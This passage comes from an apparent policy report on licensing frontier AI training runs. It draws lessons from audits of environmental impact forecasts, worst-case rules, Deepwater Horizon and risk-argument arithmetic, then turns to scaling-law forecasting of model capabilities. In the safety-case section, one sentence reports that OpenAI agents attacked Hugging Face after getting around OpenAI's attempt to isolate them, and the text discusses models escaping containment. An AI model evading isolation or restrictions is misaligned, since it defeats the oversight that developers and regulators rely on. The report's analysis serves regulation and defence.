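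The reservoir had never had a formal assessment, so Clark and colleagues took its predictions mostly from parliamentary hearings. These were about as accurate as the predictions in the three formal statements. Four projects are too few to prove much, but the result does not support the idea that a formal procedure improves forecasts.

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, got better results from 28 British projects. They could audit 488 of 865 predictions, judged 79 percent of those accurate or nearly accurate, and found only six effects that had not been predicted. Missing data and vague wording were again among the main reasons the other predictions could not be audited.

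Australian results were less favourable. Ralf Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50 percent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?*. His 1991 paper gives an average accuracy of 44 percent for important numerical predictions that could be tested, and 33 percent where the harm turned out worse than predicted. *Environmental auditing* (1992), a narrower audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia, found encouraging accuracy, although missing monitoring data prevented many of the checks.

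### Mines and wind farms

Each of these audits mixes trivial forecasts with important ones. An audit of a single kind of harm can show more clearly whether the important forecasts were right.

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) examined 25 American metal mines. Nearly all the impact statements it reviewed had predicted that water would meet the relevant standards once the mine's protective measures were in place. Mining caused pollution above those standards at 19 of the 25 mines. Nine mines developed acid drainage, which forms when exposed rock reacts with air and water, and the statements for eight of them had described the risk as low or omitted it.

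The environmental campaign group Earthworks published the study, and the researchers picked mines partly because their records were easy to obtain, so the exact percentage may not hold for all mines. But these limitations don't easily explain the overall pattern. Regulators generally could not approve a mine unless its statement forecast acceptable water quality, so a favorable forecast gave them very little information.

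The study also qualifies Culhane's good news about mitigation, because a measure can be carried out as promised and still fail. Kuipers and colleagues found that failed mitigation was the most common cause of damage to water. Of the 15 mines that polluted surface water, 11 had forecast little effect with mitigation, but only four had forecast little effect without it. Looking only at mines that polluted favours the more pessimistic forecast. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* reports that assessors in several countries often describe mitigation as effective without a transparent justification.

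Audits since 2010 have been no more reassuring. Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues, in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms* (2012), studied 53 proposed wind farm sites near the Strait of Gibraltar, a major route for migrating birds. Before construction, observers spent more than 7,000 hours counting birds. Officials used the counts to help rate the danger of each site, and approved 20. Once the turbines were running, staff searched for carcasses every day and found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures.

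The collision risk forecast for wind farms had no clear relationship with the number of birds killed. The assessments were careful and quantitative, but they assumed that more birds would mean more collisions. They also measured risk for each wind farm as a whole, although deaths depend heavily on the land around each turbine.

Officials had mostly approved the sites that looked safest, so the audit could not show whether more birds would have died at the rejected sites. The counts may have helped identify the worst sites without helping to rank the others. A regulator that refused the most alarming training runs would have the same problem, because it would never find out what those models could have done.

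Forecasts of benefits should be audited too, because officials weigh them against the harm. In Culhane's study, economic forecasts scored lower than physical, biological and social ones. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found in *Years late and millions short* that three coal mines in British Columbia had delivered 59 percent of the jobs and 34 percent of the tax revenue predicted in their assessments. The province's mining association called the information outdated, according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*.

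*Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) extends the audit to 27 mines in the province. Thirteen had never operated. The 11 operating mines with enough data produced about half the output their owners had forecast, counting periods of delay or temporary closure as zero output. The researchers could make only 55 of the 81 comparisons that should have been possible, because companies do not have to report most of the figures. The Canada Climate Law Initiative's *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (2025) found that no government agency systematically checks whether the forecast benefits arrive.

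### Why the results differ

| Audit | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Culhane | 239 forecast effects from 29 US statements | 29, 45 or 64 percent accurate, depending on the treatment of vague forecasts |
| Clark and colleagues | 77 of 791 predictions for four UK projects | 57 percent accurate |
| Wood and colleagues | 488 of 865 predictions for 28 UK projects | 79 percent accurate or nearly so |
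| Buckley | Testable predictions with numbers, from Australian statements | Average accuracy of 44 percent |
| Kuipers and colleagues | Water quality at 25 US mines | 76 percent exceeded standards |
| Ferrer and colleagues | Bird deaths at 20 Spanish wind farms | No clear relationship with forecast risk |
| *Does regulation delay mines?* | Output, jobs and tax at 27 Canadian mines | About half the forecast output at operating mines |

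Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The two British audits divide the number of accurate predictions by the number that the auditors could judge. If they had divided by all the predictions they found, Wood and colleagues' rate would fall from 79 to 44 percent, and Clark and colleagues' from 57 to 6 percent. The lower figures show what share of all the predictions had been confirmed. They are not fair measures of accuracy either, because a forecast that nobody can check may still be right.

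Auditors also define accuracy in different ways. Suppose an agency forecasts 100 new jobs and the project creates 50. An auditor who checks only whether employment rose will call the forecast right, one who requires a close number will call it wrong, and one who scores the degree of accuracy may give it 50 percent. Buckley's average is a score of this last kind, so it does not mean that 44 percent of the predictions were correct.

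These judgements often rest on thin evidence. Clark and colleagues relied mostly on local experts, and sought other opinions when an expert was interpreting events instead of reporting measurements. When one of Culhane's investigators classified 288 forecasts a second time, 11.5 percent of the entries differed from the first round. So trained readers can disagree about what a forecast means even before they consider whether it came true.

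### The argument over numbers

Peter Duinker presented the paper "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!" at the Banff conference. He argued that people learn from a forecast mainly when it visibly fails, because a success may just be luck. He also thought that officials take environmental effects more seriously when they are expressed in numbers, as costs and revenues always are.

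His example was deer in New Brunswick. The province believed that deer needed mature forest for shelter in winter, so it made logging companies keep trees on 60 to 70 percent of each wintering area. The companies could show that they had complied, and they knew what it had cost them. But nobody had forecast deer numbers with and without the rule, so nobody could tell whether it helped the deer.

Duinker wanted each forecast to state the size of the change and the area and period it covered, with a probability where the event was uncertain. He defined an impact as the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. A before-and-after comparison is therefore not enough to establish an impact, because a deer population that declined after a project began might have declined anyway.

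Culhane disagreed, replying that Congress had made agencies write thousands of impact statements so that officials would think about consequences, consider alternatives and face public criticism, not so that "number-crunching evaluators could test nice data". The forecast about the St. Paul school was frustrating to audit but sensible, because the school had plenty of room and planners didn't need to know the exact number of new pupils.

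Culhane's answer is persuasive for a procedural duty like NEPA's. It is much weaker if a regulator has to decide whether a risk is low enough to permit, because the regulator then needs to know what the applicant is claiming. Culhane himself accepted that an unquantifiable forecast is useless for calculating a project's net benefits. But a precise figure can look more reliable than it is. Giving a range with a stated probability reduces that danger, but assessors often leave out their uncertainty. EIANZ suggests that some do so to appear confident and avoid challenge.

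### Writing a safety forecast that can fail

A developer applying for a pre-training licence should therefore write forecasts that could be proved wrong. Suppose it writes, "The model is not expected to give novices significant help with cyberattacks." This has the same weakness as the school forecast, because whatever the model did, the developer could say that the help was not significant or that the people involved were not novices.

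A testable version, with invented figures, might read: "Within 30 days of the end of training, an evaluator appointed by the regulator will give the 20 hacking tasks listed in this application to 200 people with no security training. Half will use the model with its safeguards off, and the rest will use only tools that were on sale when we applied. We think there is a 90 percent chance that the first group's success rate will be no more than 10 percentage points above the second group's."

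If the second group completes 15 percent of the tasks, the forecast holds if the first completes 22 percent but fails if the first completes 40 percent, and nobody can then argue about the wording. The second group also provides the comparison Duinker wanted and avoids the problem at the steelworks, where nobody could separate one source of pollution from the others. The evidence will exist because the application specifies who must collect it and when.

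The test is only a proxy for real attacks, just as the count of passing birds was a proxy for collisions. A developer could predict the score perfectly and still be wrong about the danger, so the regulator would have to ask why a model that succeeds at these tasks should be expected to succeed at crime.

A single miss would not show that the developer is bad at forecasting, since the developer gave each forecast a 10 percent chance of failing. A longer record is more informative. Out of 20 such forecasts, about two should fail, and if the forecasts are independent, five or more would fail only about 4 percent of the time. Forecasts about the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model that is better than expected at one task is probably better than expected at others. The regulator would therefore need a record covering several models.

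Developers could protect that record by giving very wide ranges. A forecast that novices will improve by between zero and 80 percentage points is almost certain to be right but useless to the regulator. Such a range may still be honest. If the regulator considers anything above 20 points unacceptable, a range of zero to 10 supports approval, whereas a range of zero to 80 means the developer does not know whether its model will be acceptable. In the second case, the regulator should rely on security and early tests, or refuse, rather than push the developer to state a narrower range than it believes. How narrow an honest range can be depends on what anyone can know about a model before training it.

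The experience with the mines is a reason to ask developers for each forecast twice, once with safeguards off and once with them on. The difference between the two is the developer's claim about how well its safeguards work, which evaluators can test separately. Developers should also state in the application which forecasts depend on the design, so that they have to replace those forecasts if they change the plan. Otherwise many forecasts could become obsolete before anyone checks them, as many did at the steelworks. Forecasts of rare accidents need different treatment, because most will never be tested.

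If approval depends on the forecast, developers will be tempted to forecast whatever earns approval, as the mining companies apparently did. Large fines for missing a forecast would discourage this but would also encourage vaguer forecasts. A regulator would do better to reject vague forecasts at the start and use past errors to correct later forecasts. If a developer's forecasts for its last three models were each about 15 points too low, the regulator could add 15 points to the next one before deciding whether to allow the training run.

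## How assessments handled rare and catastrophic accidents

Researchers can learn little about catastrophes from audits of ordinary forecasts. If an agency estimates that a project has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster and nothing goes wrong, the true chance could still have been one in 10. Yet laws on frontier AI mostly address disasters of this kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the loss of control of a model. The best environmental evidence comes from the few projects that had serious accidents, where researchers can compare the accident with what the assessors expected.

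### Four energy projects

Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee made this comparison for four American energy projects in a paper for the Banff conference, where Culhane also presented his audit. To be included, a project had to have had an assessment, an accident and monitoring afterwards. A shortage of data was the main limit on which projects they could choose.

The worst forecasts concerned West Hackberry, a government storage site in Louisiana for up to 60 million barrels of crude oil. The two impact statements from 1977 dealt mainly with spills during transport. They predicted that any fires would be localized and treated the risk of injury to workers as too small to consider further. In September 1978, a crew was removing pipe from a well when a seal slipped and oil came to the surface. The vapour caught fire, killing one worker and seriously injuring another. The well released 72,000 barrels,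 and the fire burned for six days.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did much better. In 1976 it estimated that a large loss of coolant from the second reactor would give people within 50 miles a combined dose of about 1,100 person-rem (the sum of each person's radiation dose in rem). In March 1979, less than 14 months after receiving its operating licence, the reactor lost its coolant and part of the core melted. Later estimates of the dose ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900. Hunsaker and Lee thought the agreement remarkable, and doubted only the Commission's view that such an event was very unlikely.

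The agreement was partly luck. The Commission had assumed a large loss of coolant without further failures. The real accident involved a combination that nobody had foreseen: someone had left valves closed by mistake, another valve stuck open, and the operators switched off pumps that were supplying cooling water.

The other two cases were less dramatic. At an experimental brine and gas well in Louisiana, the blowout that assessors considered the worst case never happened, and leaks from two storage pits did about as much damage as predicted or less. Assessors of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline expected spilled oil to kill the tundra plants it covered. Some plants grew back after two of three spills, but at one spill the cleanup crews did at least as much damage as the oil by trampling the soil, which no one had predicted.

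A forecast of a rare accident can look misdirected for years before the accident happens. Hunsaker and Lee noted that the Alaskan assessors had studied tanker spills in more depth than land spills, although only land spills had occurred. In 1989, four years after the conference, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef after loading oil from the pipeline and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels.

Hunsaker and Lee mainly concluded that accidents need more careful analysis when a technology is new, or new to an area. At both Louisiana sites, people who knew the oil industry responded quickly and limited the damage. The crews in Alaska had little experience of oil on tundra, and the owners of Three Mile Island had little experience of running reactors. The conclusion is plausible and would apply strongly to frontier models, but it rests on four cases. Since Hunsaker and Lee chose only projects that had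 accidents, their paper can't show whether agencies generally underestimate the odds of one. Even a correct estimate of one in 1,000 looks wrong if you examine only the project where the accident happened.

### The worst-case rule

For eight years, a regulation that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 governed what federal agencies had to do when they could not estimate a serious danger. An agency first had to try to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice. If the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

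The leading case, *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (Fifth Circuit, 1983), concerned a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas. Tankers already using the bay averaged 50,000 deadweight tons, and the new port would take ships of up to 320,000. Nearly all the state's commercial fishing depended on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay. The Sierra Club wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to study the effects of a supertanker losing its whole cargo there. The Corps had modelled only an average spill over 24 hours, but had concluded that any substantial spill would have a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The trial judge saw that the model did not support this conclusion, yet ruled that a worst-case analysis would add nothing.

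The appeals court disagreed. It found the impact statement inadequate and reversed the decision to grant the permits (Environmental Law Reporter, *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, 1983). The court held that if there is enough data to evaluate an impact without unreasonable speculation, an agency may not skip it merely because it is improbable (as summarized in a later review of offshore drilling, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies*, 2010).

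Supporters of the worst-case rule thought it made agencies admit what harm they were risking. The Environmental Law Reporter (1985) described a worst case as a way to explore the limits of an uncertainty that an agency could not remove. In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark*, a 1983 dispute over herbicides, the Ninth Circuit said the rule required agencies to disclose the risks of proceeding without better information. Some supporters also suspected that agencies resisted worst-case analysis because they did not want to admit the harm their favourite programmes might do.

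The council came to think the rule encouraged agencies to invent disasters. When it replaced the rule, it complained that the old version could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation" (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986). Most of the 184 comments on its proposal favoured a change, though 81 came from business and only 30 from public interest groups. The new rule still covered unlikely catastrophes, but only if "credible scientific evidence" supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture".

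| | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| When it applied | The agency could not obtain important information about serious harm | The same, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| What the agency had to analyse | The worst case | Harms with credible scientific support, including unlikely catastrophes |
| Probability | Required | Encouraged if reliable |
| Weighing the project's need against the risk | While writing the statement | After completing it |

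People disagreed about how much the new rule let agencies leave out. Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, describes it as a probability threshold and doubts that it would change agencies' practice by itself. The Council on Environmental Quality said that missing information triggered the duty, and that scientific credibility was only a standard for the evidence. Agencies also had to include responsible opposing views, so they could not choose only the experts who agreed with them.

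Requiring a worst-case analysis would cause trouble in a law on AI, and so would limiting the analysis to risks supported by credible scientific evidence. A worst case has no obvious limit. For a large training run it might be human extinction, and every developer could paste the same paragraph into every application, which wouldn't help a regulator work out which run was more dangerous. Requiring credible scientific evidence would exclude the wildest scenarios, but evidence about a new technology usually comes from using it. A developer could leave out a danger because nobody, including the developer, had studied it yet. Requiring assessments to discuss opposing views would help here, since many respected researchers have described ways that a model could cause a catastrophe.

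I think the 1978 version would work better if a law limited it to named failures. The Galveston opponents asked the Corps only about the loss of one ship's cargo. An equivalent for AI would be to assume that a thief copies the weights halfway through training and to describe what the thief could do with them.

The 1986 version of the rule was the last to bind all agencies. In *Methow Valley*, the Supreme Court confirmed that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis. The rule ended with the repeal of the council's NEPA regulations. An agency may keep similar wording in its own procedures, but the statute refers only to reasonably foreseeable effects and does not mention unlikely catastrophes.

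### Deepwater Horizon

The 1986 rule was in force when federal officials approved the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. It leaked oil for 87 days, causing what the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* calls the worst oil spill in American history.

The Council on Environmental Quality found that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had described blowouts in some detail in a 2000 assessment and estimated that stopping one in deep water could take 60 to 120 days. The agency recommended more research but decided that none of it was important enough to delay drilling. In a 2007 impact statement, it put the chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more in the central Gulf at 69 to 86 percent over 40 years. It also considered spills above 10,000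 barrels but generally concluded that their effects would not be catastrophic.

The agency had evidence that a much larger spill was possible. In 1979 a Mexican well in the same gulf, Ixtoc I, blew out and leaked between 10,000 and 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. The agency discussed Ixtoc when describing the effects of oil on wildlife, but left it out when calculating how likely spills were because it had happened outside American waters. BP, the company drilling Macondo, had told the agency that its worst case was a leak of 162,000 barrels a day, but none of the environmental assessments included that figure. Officials approved BP's plan under a categorical exclusion dating from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common, and they legally had only 30 days to decide.

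The council did not judge whether the assessments were legally adequate, but it reported that the agency had not considered a spill of this size reasonably foreseeable because it relied on the history of spills in American waters. The 1986 rule allowed for rare catastrophes, and both Ixtoc and BP's own figure look like credible evidence. The agency's choice of which past spills to count was therefore a bigger problem than the rule's wording.

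A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. By 1995 companies had begun 901 wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet without a major blowout. By 2010 the total was 3,754, with one disaster. Suppose that one in 3,754 was the true rate all along. The chance of seeing no disaster in the first 901 wells was then about 79 percent:

(1 − 1/3,754)^901 ≈ 0.79

So the clean record was to be expected, whether or not a disaster was coming. Developers have trained far fewer frontier models than oil companies have drilled deepwater wells. A record of 50 such models without a catastrophe would not rule out a risk of about 6 percent per model, because at that risk a run of 50 without one would still happen nearly one time in 20. A new model is also usually more capable than those in the record, just as Macondo was drilled in deeper water than most earlier wells.

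### The laboratory in Boston

Assessors can also treat one accident as the worst case when a worse one is possible. Boston University planned a laboratory in Boston, with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to study some of the most dangerous germs. After NIH drafted an extra risk assessment, Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review it.

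The National Research Council's *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007) praised NIH for letting local people help choose the germs for its scenarios, but the chosen germs did not represent a worst case. The reviewers wanted NIH to include some that spread easily between people, and to use a model that took proper account of population density. The omission mattered for the choice of site. The neighbours cared about how an escape in a crowded city compared with one in the countryside, and the two may look little different if the germ hardly spreads.

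NIH started again, this time asking the National Research Council for advice as it went. In 2011 the council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* called a nearly complete draft a substantial improvement, and NIH published its *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* in July 2012. Independent reviewers had improved the analysis, but the process took almost five years, and the university had finished the building in 2008. A decision on a training licence could not take nearly that long, so the regulator would have to choose the scenarios before a developer applied.

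### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a careful assessment of a rare disaster has a problem that more data about the disaster will not solve. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is valid only if the argument behind it is sound. They call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The true probability of catastrophe is then:

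P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(X|A) is the figure in the safety report, which is the risk if the argument is sound. P(not A) is the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the risk if it does.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and you think the risk would be one in a hundred if it were. The total is:

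0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. (Ord and colleagues also use one in a thousand for the risk if the argument fails, which gives about one in a million.)

One in a thousand is a fairly low estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high and the science is good. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese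 fisherman.

Some people feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One study put the risk from an American accelerator below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, far higher than the risk the study estimated. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the argument. It had not accounted for the fact that people can only be alive on a planet that has survived, which makes Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers corrected for this and still found the risk tiny.

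*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. It reports that a physicist described the chance of the Large Hadron Collider making a dangerous black hole as below 10^−40. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is much larger, so a judge learns little from that number.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument could in principle lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but if the estimate is already close to zero, almost any error would raise it. Another objection is that their formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but even someone who gave it only a 10 percent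 chance of being right would have to raise the one in a billion estimate in their example about a hundredfold.

The objection about tiny probabilities has less force for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that it is beside the point because the suggested probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. Higher probabilities also make the formula less useful. If a developer admitted a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a regulator could refuse the licence without looking for hidden flaws. The formula matters when a developer claims that the risk is very small, as licence applicants usually would.

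### What this means for a safety case before training

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's safety case puts the risk from a training run at one in 10,000. The regulator thinks there is a one in five chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a hundred risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is about one in 480:

0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0021

The one-in-five figure is a guess, since nobody has a record of how often such arguments fail. But one in a thousand would be hard to defend, because physicists relied on theories that others had tested for decades, whereas the developer would be writing about a model that does not yet exist. METR found important weaknesses even in Anthropic's arguments about finished models.

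If the developer spent months improving its calculation until it claimed a risk of one in a million, the total risk would barely change, to one in 500. If it instead reduced the chance that a failed argument leads to catastrophe from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the total would fall to about one in 3,600. It might do this with stronger security, smaller steps between checkpoints, or a shutdown procedure that works even if the model is far more capable than expected. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to what would happen if a safety case were wrong than to its final risk estimate. Worst-case analysis is useful for the same reason, as long as it starts from a particular failure.

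A second argument for safety helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. The physicists at Geneva argued that black holes would evaporate, and also that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes could be dangerous. For a training run, the developer might argue that the model will lack dangerous abilities, and separately that it could not escape the test environment even if it had them. If each argument has a one in five chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 25. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk is about one in 2,000.

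Failures of the forecast and of containment are probably not independent. A model much more capable than forecast is also more likely to escape containment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. The developer would therefore have to show that its containment would hold against a model with capabilities well above the forecast range.

The arithmetic also restricts what a legislature can sensibly demand. Suppose a law allowed a training run only if the risk of catastrophe was below one in a million. If the developer's safety argument had a one in five chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be below one in 200,000. The developer would need a separate argument for that number, which could be flawed too. In practice the regulator would have to refuse every run or accept figures that nobody believed.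 It would be more honest to set a higher limit or require a list of specific protections.

Regulators can test part of a safety case without waiting for a disaster. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the method behind a risk estimate also correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A developer could forecast how often an interim copy of the model will try to get around a restriction, or how many attempted break-ins its security staff will miss in a drill. Errors in these forecasts would be a reason to distrust the estimate for catastrophes, but accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because a catastrophe may have causes that small accidents do not share. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team defend the assessment while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the teams taking turns to revise their work. The developer could pay for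 the second team, but the regulator should choose it.

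## What can be known about a model before it is trained

A developer that writes a safety case before a training run has to forecast the model's properties, and some are much easier to forecast than others. The evidence it could file covers four subjects: training loss, which measures how well the model predicts text; capabilities, which are what the model can do; propensities, which are what it tends to do when it has a choice; and the developer's own safeguards, which include its security, shutdown procedure, monitoring and stopping rules.

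Developers can forecast loss very accurately, but a regulator has little use for the number. They can forecast capabilities roughly, but they can hardly forecast propensities at all. The safeguards need much less forecasting, because most exist before training starts and an inspector can test them.

### Training loss

During the main run, the model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. Each time, the software takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is the average of these numbers, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8 percent for the correct piece, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15 percent.

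Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and a common version is:

L(C) = L0 + aC^(−b)

L(C) is the loss after an amount of computation C. L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because nobody can always guess the next word. The number a sets the size of the gap between L(C) and L0, and b sets how quickly that gap closes as C grows. A developer estimates L0, a and b from small trial runs, then puts the full run's computation into the formula to predict its loss.

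Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer carries out three trials and measures computation in multiples of the smallest one.

| Run | Computation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest trial | 1 | 2.50 |
| Second trial | 10 | 2.27 |
| Third trial | 100 | 2.10 |
| Full run (forecast) | 10,000 | 1.90 |

A curve with L0 = 1.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.15 fits the three trials. The forecast for the full run is then:

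1.7 + 0.8 × 10,000^(−0.15) ≈ 1.7 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.90

Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the developer measured the third trial's loss 0.01 too high, its forecast for the full run would rise by about 0.04. Real developers run more trials than this, partly to reduce such errors.

The best-known success, now mainly of historical interest, is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve of this kind to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss matched it closely. OpenAI also made a good forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, although the model did worse than expected on the easiest ones.

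The same report includes a misleading trend. One test had models judge whether a bet had been a sensible decision, regardless of whether it won. Models had been getting worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have forecast a further decline.

A scaling law also assumes that the developer keeps increasing its data along with its computation. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that separates the two:

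L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of text it trains on, and E is the loss that nothing can remove. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their experiments. For their 70-billion-weight model, the size term came to about 0.08 and the text term to about 0.16. Training ten times as many weights on the same text would cut the size term to about 0.04 and leave the text term unchanged.

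Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text (a token is a word or piece of a word), and notes that leading models at the start of 2025 trained on around 15 trillion. A developer that runs short of fresh text, or replaces it with text that other models wrote, can't assume that its old curve still applies and would have to run new trials with the new data.

### From loss to capabilities

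A regulator would want to know what a model could do, and would not refuse a licence just because the model's predicted loss was 1.90. Loss tracks practical ability reasonably well across many useful tasks, according to Caputo, but models occasionally have abilities that nobody predicted.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured how large forecasting errors are. They gave six forecasting methods only the results of the older models in a set of 38, then compared each method's forecasts with the newer models' scores on six tests. Some methods predicted test scores directly from training computation or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on which of two models' answers people preferred, and then converted it into a test score with an S-shaped curve.

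For the leading models, the best method had a typical error of about 8 percentage points and the worst about 20, using an average that gives extra weight to large misses. An error of 8 points is small enough to be useful when the forecast is far from the regulator's limit. A developer's forecast that its model will complete 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks is reassuring if the regulator would start to worry at 60 percent, but it helps little if the limit is 25 percent.

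The two most accurate methods started from the model's release date and did not use its training computation. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that the date captures improvements in algorithms as well as the growth of computation. This is awkward for licensing, because planned computation is the main technical fact a developer can state in its application, and forecasts based on computation were less accurate than those based on the release date.

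The backtests also covered short periods, some only two months long. A developer applying before a four-month run, with more training to follow, would have to forecast further ahead, and its errors would probably be larger.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how well AI agents would perform in January 2026. On a test of repairing faults in real software, they expected a score of 54 percent from a model with simple tools and 87 percent from one with the best tools available. The best published scores around that date were about 81 percent, so the second forecast was slightly too high. They were much less certain about a test of AI research. Their best guess was that agents would match human experts around December 2026, but their 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to inform a decision about a particular training run.

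A model's performance depends heavily on its tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired about 33 percent of the software faults with the researchers' simple tools and 62 percent with the best public ones. People improve such tools after a model's release, so what the model will be able to do depends partly on future work.

A model's average performance is also easier to forecast than its individual abilities. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work by David Owen, who could predict performance across a large collection of tasks but not on individual ones. This is a serious limitation for safety evidence because a regulator usually worries about a few particular skills. A developer might correctly forecast its model's average science score and still not know whether the model could troubleshoot a failed step in making a virus.

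### Why steady progress can look sudden

Arithmetic explains some surprises. If all 100 steps of a cyberattack must succeed, and a model completes each one independently with probability p, its chance of completing the attack is p^100.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 98 percent | 13 percent |
| 99 percent | 37 percent |
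| 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

When a model's success rate on each step rises from 95 to 99 percent, an attack that was almost certain to fail becomes a real danger. An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would see almost none for several generations of models, and then a sharp increase.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that many apparently sudden abilities are of this kind. Performance that jumps under one way of scoring a test can improve smoothly under another. This is encouraging for forecasters, because a developer could measure how reliably its small models complete each step, extend that curve to a larger model, and calculate the chance that it would complete the whole attack.

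The calculation would still be sensitive to small forecasting errors. If the developer forecasts a 98 percent chance of success at each step and the model achieves 99 percent, its chance of completing a 100-step attack is 37 percent rather than the forecast 13 percent. An average across steps can also mislead, because real attacks have a few hard steps and many easy ones.

Models can also recover from mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time but notices every failure and tries once more, with the same chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 99.75 percent, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.6 to 78 percent. A developer could cause this change by teaching the model to check its own work, without improving its first attempts. A forecast based on first attempts by small models would not predict any of this improvement.

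### The trend and the models that beat it

The research group Epoch AI publishes a useful record for testing forecasts, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. Globaia explains that only differences between models' scores on this scale are meaningful. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

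Extending that line to 12 November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90 percent chance that the next leading model would score between 164.5 and 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch's newsletter reported a score of 174 two days later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within about a week. Both models were at the top of the expected range, six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

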